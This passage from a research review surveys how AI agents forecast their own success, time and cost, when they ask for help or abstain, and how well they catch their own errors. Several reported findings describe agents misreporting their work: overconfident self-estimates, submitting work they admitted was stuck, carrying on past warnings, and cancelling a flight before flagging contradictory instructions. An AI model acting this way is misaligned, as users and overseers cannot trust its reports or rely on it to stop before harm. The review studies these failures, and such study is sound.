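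Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, and that the models did badly because those estimates were too high. This seems right, but the test is lenient. A model that accepts 95% of its contracts agrees with a cut-off of zero 95% of the time, whatever it estimates for each task. The apparent risk aversion also has another possible explanation. If a model's 70% forecasts come true only half the time and it corrects for this, it could sensibly use a cut-off of 0.7 even if it weights losses and gains equally. The calculation treats stated probabilities as the model's real beliefs, and Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ.

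The stakes were always $1 on each side, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would need better odds before attempting a task if failure cost $4. Either all the models solved a given task or all of them failed it, so a model could have scored perfectly just by judging how hard tasks are in general. Better self-prediction would also help a model that someone is using to do harm avoid the attempts most likely to fail and draw attention.

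### Small and large models on terminal tasks

Agents now do longer tasks than writing one function. In an October 2026 study, Suvarna and colleagues collected forecasts for such tasks, which included configuring a server or repairing a code repository through typed commands. The model saw only the task description and had no access to the environment. The researchers asked the model for five estimates per task, averaged them, and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts.

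They tested two small models that can run on a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Each has 9 billion parameters, while the large model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion. TBLite, the easier test, has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89. The fourth row of the table gives the Brier score for always forecasting the model's own success rate.

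| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TBLite | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence, TBLite | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Brier score, TBLite | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast, TBLite | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

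The large model, GLM-5.2, was the least overconfident on both tests. This is partly because it had less room to be overconfident, since a model that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. GLM-5.2's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was fairly similar to Tmax-9B's on TBLite, but GLM-5.2 was 7 points less overconfident.

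All three models lowered their forecasts for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was harder, but by 2 or 3 points less than their success rates fell. The accuracy of the forecasts varied a lot from task to task. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance on one task, which was low for that model, but solved it in only 1 of 32 attempts.

None of the models beat the constant forecast on TBLite. Overconfidence raises the Brier score by its square, which adds 0.14 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.05 for Tmax-9B and 0.02 for GLM-5.2. Without overconfidence, the scores would be about 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19, roughly the same as forecasting the model's average success rate for every attempt. The forecasts may still rank the tasks usefully, but Suvarna and colleagues did not measure discrimination separately.

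Under the decision rule, these errors can turn an expected profit into a loss. Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast on TBLite was about 80%. If it attempted every task, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure, that forecast would imply a profit of $0.60 per task, but it would actually lose $0.16. GLM-5.2 would make money on the same terms. If each failure cost $4 and each success still earned $1, its average forecast of about 86% would imply a profit of $0.30 per task, but it would lose about $0.36.

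The comparison includes only one large model, GLM-5.2, which is not the strongest available. The best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard complete 87.4% of the tasks, 25 percentage points more than GLM-5.2 did in this comparison.

### Asking for help

An agent with a poor chance of success often has a better option than declining. If it lacks a detail that the user knows, it can ask. If the answer would raise the chance of success from p to p′, and the agent would attempt the task either way, the answer is worth (p′ − p)(G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. The agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. For example, if success gains $1, raising the chance from 0.85 to 0.95 is worth $0.20 when a failure costs $1 and $0.50 when it costs $4.

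In practice, the agent has to notice that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) added three to five obstacles to each of 300 programming and database tasks. An obstacle was a missing detail, an ambiguous request or a contradiction, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Agents could ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that had the answers. Guessing rarely worked, because the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models completed at most 5% of the time without asking.

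They scored the questions with Ask-F1, which combines recall (the share of obstacles the agent asked about) with precision (the share of its questions that concerned an obstacle):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five obstacles has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its score is only 14.5%. The table gives the results on database tasks. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

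| Model | Completed with all details given | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

No model completed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks. Completion rates understate the agents' judgement, because an agent that misses just one of four obstacles fails the task. Recall is a fairer measure, and it was very low for the two GPT models. Trinh and colleagues report that these models seldom noticed gaps and instead went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a different weakness, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is monitoring without control. In 45% of its failures to follow the user's intent, it acknowledged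 in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

All four models are now out of date, and newer ones do much better. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. None of the April models reached 62% on recall, precision or Ask-F1.

Newer models may still rarely ask questions when a task doesn't force them to. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Explicit instructions had more effect. On tasks that involved taking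 an action, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, compared with 16% where the user told them to go ahead. The contrast with HiL-Bench may come from its tasks, on which an agent that guesses almost always fails.

### When a question is still useful

Models can't detect some gaps before they start a task. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but not the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A forecast based only on the description will miss the same gaps, so an agent may have to start a task before it can tell whether to take it on.

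Waiting to get a missing detail can also hurt an agent's performance. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the average chance of at least one success in three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools. "Goal" means that the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means that it didn't know which data to use.

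| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the usual number of actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that doesn't know its goal should ask almost immediately. Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task, but by then the advantage over never knowing them is only 0.03, measured on a small number of tasks. Learning about a rule or limit can help even later. On code repairs, it still raised the chance of success from 0.56 to 0.68 after 90% of the work was done.

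The researchers then observed three models working on their own in 100 sessions each, with a detail missing from every task. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing detail was the goal, even the two models that asked usually did so too late. Developers have since replaced these models too.

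Asking more often isn't always better. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose paper *LHAW* is the source of these tasks, ran agents on each incomplete version several times to see whether the missing detail mattered. In some versions the agents reliably worked out the detail themselves, so a question would only have wasted the user's time. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few.

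### Knowing when not to act

Sometimes an agent should stop, however capable it is. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should do the job in one version and refuse or ask in the other, for instance if a tool it needs is missing or two records contradict each other. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and deciding at random scores at most 25%.

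The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Success on one version of a pair barely predicted success on the other (the average correlation was −0.10), which suggests that better problem-solving alone won't produce better restraint. Models were best at noticing that they lacked the necessary tools (67% of pairs right) and worst at handling conflicting evidence (28%). The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models have since replaced both.

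Under the decision rule, a larger loss should make an agent more cautious, but the models declined about as often when the task would change something, such as deleting a file (58.5% of the cases where they should have declined), as when it only required a report (61.8%). In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already received it in a tool's output and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which was too late to help the traveller.

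### Forecasting time

Whether a job is worth starting also depends on how long it will take and what it will cost. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs without a time limit. The typical error is the average factor by which a forecast was too high or too low.

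| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time taken | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Average forecast relative to time taken | 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Typical error | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

People tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their work will take. The agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real times, so a user could improve Sol's considerably by dividing them by three. That wouldn't work for Fable 5.1, because its forecasts were only slightly too high on average but still missed by a factor of 2.6. Most of its error therefore varies from task to task.

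Working to a deadline was a separate skill. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work, Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of only 1.18. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, it appeared to finish early and then waited until the time was up.

Older models did worse. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models' forecasts were four to seven times too long, with models predicting minutes for tasks that took them seconds. On pairs of tasks designed so that the harder-sounding one was quicker, GPT-5 picked the right order only 18% of the time. These errors may occur because models repeat how long a person would need. The newer agents seem to account partly for the difference between themselves and people. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional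 would take about four times as long as it would.

### Forecasting cost

When models predict cost, they err in the opposite direction. AI companies usually charge by the token, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models forecast their token use on 500 coding tasks. Each agent could explore the code and run commands before making its forecast. All eight underestimated, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the figures may be out of date.

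This mistake is easy to make because an agent rereads the whole conversation at each step. If it takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it produces or receives 50,000 tokens of new material but reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 1.3 million. An agent that counts only the new material will greatly underestimate how many tokens it will use, and the underestimates were indeed worst for the tokens that agents read.

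No forecast could have been very precise, because the number of tokens a model uses on the same task varies by chance. Over four runs, the highest count was typically about twice the lowest. Forecasting also uses tokens: 32% as many as the task for Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as many as the task for two older Claude models.

A trial run may be a better guide. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) uses the costs of other tasks to predict what a coding task will cost under different settings, without querying the agent. The median error was 161% before any run of the new task, 36% after one run, which cost $0.11, and 25% after ten. The method has been tested on only five tasks. It is most useful for repeated work, because a trial run of a one-off task may already complete it.

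## Judging progress during the work and the result afterwards

After an hour on a bug, an agent has read the code, run some commands and perhaps seen a test fail. If this evidence made its estimates of success more accurate, the programmer could set a rule for the night, such as stopping any job whose estimate falls below 20%. In the morning, the programmer could review only the patches with low estimates.

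Hathidara argues that an estimate made partway through a task should be the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The probability that the latest step was correct is a poor substitute, because long tasks can usually be done in several ways, with no single correct next step.

This target has a useful consequence. Let h stand for everything the agent has seen by some point, and let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds. If every estimate is right, then at any stage of the work:

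Average of P(Y = 1 | h) over all attempts = P(Y = 1)

Suppose an agent will fix 40 of 100 bugs, and at the start it estimates a 0.4 chance of fixing each one. Halfway through each attempt, it revises its estimates to 0.7 for 50 of the bugs, of which it will fix 35, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which it will fix 5. Its AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 0.81, but its average estimate is still 0.4. New evidence should change individual estimates without changing their average. If the average rises or falls during the work, the estimates are miscalibrated at some stage. Two studies of coding agents found that the average drifted, but in opposite directions.

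### An estimate after every tool call

After their experiments on single functions, Barkan and colleagues ran a third experiment on longer tasks. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues in open-source Python projects. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, it estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

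The estimates mostly did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call for just four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

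The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't, rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and slowly but steadily on the others. For example, a model might start by giving every task about a 70% chance of success. After ten calls, it might give 90% to the tasks it will solve and 75% to the rest, but after fifty, 92% and 91%. Its estimates would distinguish the two groups best after ten calls. Several Sonnet models recovered some of this ability when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

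Part of the late drop may come from the scoring. Barkan and colleagues carried a model's last estimate forward once it had submitted, so the comparison at step 50 mixes final estimates from short attempts with current estimates from long ones. If failed attempts run longer, as they often do, a model that grows slightly more confident with every call will end up most confident on the attempts that fail.

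Four of the entries were reasoning models: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning training to help models notice mistakes and change course, but these four did no better than the others, and some did worse.

### One hundred patches before, during and after

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave the job of estimating to a second agent. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines in about four files on average. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but couldn't edit them or run any code. What else it saw depended on the stage:

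- Before the work, it had the task description and the repository.
- During the work, it had the record of the attempt up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished patch.
- In a variant of the review, it had instructions to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
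|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Bug search | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The reviews of finished patches were too optimistic by 34 to 55 percentage points. Their Brier scores were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Always stating the model's success rate, without looking at the patches, would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, which is better than any forecast, review or bug search. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful patches were below 0.3.

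The forecasts ranked the tasks slightly better than the reviews did for all three models, even though the forecasting agent had never seen a patch. The evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and 0.46 to 0.70 for reviews, and Claude's intervals overlap just as heavily. If there were no real difference, forecasts would still come out ahead for all three models one time in eight by chance, and more often here because the models attempted the same tasks. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they varied too little to rank the tasks well.

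Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was getting the exact name of an internal Chromium setting wrong without a reference to consult. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

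Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. The drop did little to separate successes from failures, as the average estimates for the two stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Under the programmer's 20% rule, many of the jobs stopped at the three-quarter mark would have gone on to succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

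Claude's average estimate then jumped from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61% for the finished patch. The last quarter of the work can't justify a jump that large, because only 27% of the patches were correct. The estimates probably depended a good deal on whether the agent was reading an unfinished record full of false starts or a tidy set of changes.

Reviewers can also err by hedging. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read finished data analyses and estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates clustered between 30 and 70. Even where the data contained a real effect, the correlation between its estimates and the actual share was only 0.34.

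### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

One task was to add an identifier for books from Project Runeberg to the search results of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The patch added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields the site requests from its search server. The ordinary reviewer noticed that the line matched how the site handles other identifiers, and gave the patch 85%.

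The reviewer instructed to find bugs traced the identifier further through the code. The search server would now return it, but the site would then drop it, because the function that assembles each result copies a fixed set of fields that didn't include the identifier. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of working, and it failed.

A gap of 60 points was unusual. On average, the bug search lowered estimates by about 12 to 15 points. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. The bug search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

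However, subtracting 12 points from every review's estimate would also have improved calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how much the bug search lowered the estimate on each task, and averaged the drops separately for patches that worked and patches that failed. If the search finds real faults, the average drop should be larger for the patches that failed.

| Model | Drop on successful patches | Drop on failed patches | p-value of the difference |
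|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the search seems to have lowered the reviewer's confidence on successes and failures alike. For Gemini and Claude, confidence dropped more on failures and the AUROC rose, as expected if the search provided real information. But with only 22 and 27 successes, neither difference is statistically significant.

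The researchers also tried correcting GPT's ordinary reviews by Platt scaling, which passes each estimate x through an S-shaped curve:

New estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to known outcomes. This reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the curve on fresh tasks, and the 0.01 appears to come from the tasks used to fit it. GPT's reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the fitted curve would be nearly flat and put nearly every new estimate close to the 35% success rate. That almost guarantees a tiny error on the same tasks. On 100 fresh tasks, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.04.

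The comparison is also uneven, since the curve, unlike the bug search, used the outcomes. The conclusion about GPT doesn't depend on this comparison, because the equal drops already suggest that the search added nothing.

Kaddour and colleagues also combined the forecast and the review. Taking the lower of the two reduced the calibration error to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude. Taking the higher gave GPT the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but made it even more overconfident.

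The reviewers were also tested on 25 tasks to see whether they favoured their own model's work. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which looks like favouritism, although GPT's patches did succeed more often in the full set of 100 tasks. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. The estimates were too high whichever model wrote the patch and whichever reviewed it, so favouring their own work can't be the main cause of the overestimates.

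### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model doing the work also gave the estimates, in the same conversation. It could see all its earlier estimates and the results of commands it had chosen to run. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, one agent read the record of another's unfinished attempt and was prompted to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. The two probably reacted differently to a failed command.

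The working model might be the more confident of the two because, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests, an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticise it. The study found that stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate with all three methods it compared, but it didn't test this explanation directly.

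The two studies also averaged different sets of estimates. Late in Barkan and colleagues' tasks, many estimates concern work the model had already submitted. Kaddour and colleagues reported estimates for finished patches separately, and those were high too. Some of the rise in Barkan and colleagues' study may therefore reflect a growing share of estimates about finished work. The tasks and most of the models also differed, and success rates were lower on SWE-bench Pro, so doubt was more often justified there.

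Who gives the estimate can't be the whole explanation. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, models acting as embodied agents judged their own progress, and their forecasts fell towards the actual outcome as they worked. Their judgements at the end were more accurate still, though all eight models remained overconfident on average. These tasks consist of several separate requirements, and an agent can often see which ones it has met, whereas it can't track its progress on a half-finished patch in this way.

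Better information seems to help in other long tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) had agents predict their own final scores on specialised tasks. The agents overestimated their scores on average, but giving them more information improved both their calibration and their results.

A direct test would collect estimates from the working model and an outside reader at the same points in the same attempts. Until somebody runs one, a programmer shouldn't assume that a rise or fall in confidence shows whether a job is going well.

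### People and chatbots on the same tasks

People usually learn something about their performance from doing a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots do too. In one experiment, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In another, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 trivia questions by choosing "more than" or "fewer than" a given number. After a short practice round with feedback, the people and chatbots predicted how many they would get right. They then did the main round without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. Each chatbot did the sketch task 30 times and the trivia task 100 times.

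| Average number of answers | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
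| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

In a sketch-recognition game, Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. ChatGPT played as well as people and predicted its score about as accurately as they did, but afterwards it overestimated its score by more than three sketches.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash describes the human pattern as predicting 18, getting 15 and then estimating about 16, but the measured adjustments were less impressive. On the sketches, people's average estimate moved by only 0.2, although the typical individual error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. On the trivia, people became too pessimistic, and their average estimate was below the 11 correct answers expected from coin-flipping.

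Both Claude models judged their trivia scores more accurately after answering than before. In a further experiment, which asked questions about a university with answers nobody could look up, Claude Haiku improved again, while a newer Sonnet model, ChatGPT and Gemini got worse. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use their experience of answering, such as how easily a word came to mind, and that chatbots lack this. The results fit this explanation only loosely, because Haiku improved both times. The experiments used chatbots from 2024 and early 2025, and 100 runs of one chatbot vary much less than 100 people do.

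The results were different for confidence in single answers. On the sketches, AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. Gemini's figure is uncertain because the model got only about 28 of its 600 guesses right.

### Confidence in a diagnosis

Models can also be underconfident after answering. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote 45 short invented cases in which a patient's memory problems came either from probable Alzheimer-type decline or from depression. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, was given each case with three prompt wordings and stated its diagnosis and confidence in the same reply. Of the 108 replies that could be scored against a correct answer, 93.5% were right, while the average confidence was 78.4%. The AUROC was 0.876.

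The model's accuracy was 93.5%, so the AUROC depends heavily on only seven errors. Five of them were among nine replies about three invented patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer's and conflicting signs of depression. The model was right 44% of the time in this group but 73% confident, so it was overconfident where it was most likely to be wrong. Across all cases, missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points. Conflicting information, which was also the main weakness of the agents in *AgentAbstain*, had no clear effect on confidence.

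Nazzal repeated the test with four other GPT models. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and GPT-5-nano 0.644. GPT-5.5 diagnosed every case correctly, so there were no wrong diagnoses to distinguish from correct ones. Its average confidence was only 78.6%, which made it more underconfident than the small model. Testing whether GPT-5.5 can recognise its own diagnostic mistakes would require cases hard enough that it gets some wrong.

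### Whether agents notice their own errors

Besides stating a percentage, agents can assess their work by testing it, and what they do after a test can show whether they have found a mistake. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, using ten models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each attempt, they located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. They rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on it to see whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it.

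In one attempt, GLM-5.2 had to complete a mathematical proof for a proof checker. Its first full proof was wrong. It ran the checker, read the error message, corrected one step and ran the checker again, and the second version passed. The agents checked their work like this in 99.5% of cases, although they weren't instructed to.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of ten models |
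|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution correct | 12% | 49% | 49% | 32% |
| Wrong solutions exposed by the first check | 70% | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| Solutions correct when the check found no error | 30% | 64% | 67% | 52% |
| Exposed errors repaired | 24% | 75% | 71% | 49% |
| Final success rate | 27% | 79% | 78% | 57% |

When a check indicated an error, there was one 93% of the time. Passing was much weaker evidence, because on average only about half of the solutions that passed were correct. When an agent reports "all tests pass" at this point, 50% or 60% confidence in its solution may therefore be more appropriate than 95%.

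The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors than the small model did, probably because the mistakes they still make are subtler. A program that crashes is easier to catch than one that mishandles a rare input. A solution that passed GPT-5.5's own check was still more likely to be correct than one that passed Qwen3.5-9B's, mainly because more of GPT-5.5's solutions were correct before checking. If GPT-5.5 had caught errors at Qwen3.5-9B's rate, about 75% of the solutions that passed its check would have been correct, instead of 64%.

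Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked this at first, so the second row is a better measure of what the checks revealed than of what the agents noticed. They also classified only the first round of checking. For GPT-5.5, repairs after that round account for about 0.51 × 0.50 × 0.75, or 19 points, of the rise from 49% to 79%. Roughly another 10 points must have come from elsewhere, probably in large part from errors that later checks revealed. Agents therefore catch more of their mistakes by the end than the figures for the first check suggest.

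Simply telling agents to check more may not help. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) added an instruction to confirm after every tool call that the result was as expected. The agents' detection rate for quiet faults, which are less obvious than visible failures, went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered two models from one family.

A model can also detect its errors without becoming more accurate. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models had a chance to revise their answers to an objective test. They were between 3 and 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, but their accuracy hardly changed. Suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and revises 4 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. It is six times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one (30% against 5%). But if it corrects only two of the wrong answers and makes all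 four of the right ones wrong, it ends up with 78 right answers.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) studied noticing an error separately from repairing it. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. It fell by 10 points or more in under 9% of Llama's errors and under 2% of the other models'. When steps with the same number were compared, confidence distinguished sound reasoning from reasoning that had already gone wrong with an AUROC of at most 0.561, where 0.5 is chance.

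Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue. Depending on the model, it recovered 4 to 23 percentage points more often than after a stated 95%. So in Nelson and Narens's terms, control worked better than monitoring, because these models could repair some of their errors once doubt appeared in the text but hardly ever expressed it themselves.

Inserted doubt also led the models to abandon correct reasoning, which lowered their success by up to 23 points. If doubt gains g points at a wrong step and loses l points at a right one, it raises success overall only when the share of doubted steps that are wrong exceeds l/(g + l). With the largest effects in the experiment, this threshold is about one half, so an outside checker's alarms would have to be correct about half the time, and more often for models that gain less from being doubted.

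## Where overconfidence comes from and how training reduces it

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers use human ratings, automatically graded tasks and other signals to turn the model into an assistant. Much of the overconfidence seems to come from post-training, so changing how it is done might reduce the problem.

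### Calibration before and after post-training

In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to options A to D in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the comparison used token probabilities, not percentages the model stated.

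Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because it uses a version of the log score, which is proper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows this by multiplying all the probabilities above some cut-off by a factor s and rescaling the total to 1. If the model gives the texts above the cut-off too much probability, setting s slightly below 1 lowers the loss, which training minimises, and if it gives them too little, setting s slightly above 1 does. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore can't be badly miscalibrated in this way.

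A calibrated model can still write many falsehoods. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it may spread its probability over 365 dates, and any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. The paper proves a rough lower limit on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training should replace these guesses with "I don't know", which moves the model's probabilities away from those of the training text. Some loss of calibration in this sense is therefore good. Users have a problem only if the model keeps guessing and presents its guesses as facts.

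### Grading that rewards guessing

The same paper argues that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

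The proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state this in the question. The expected score of an answer is then:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

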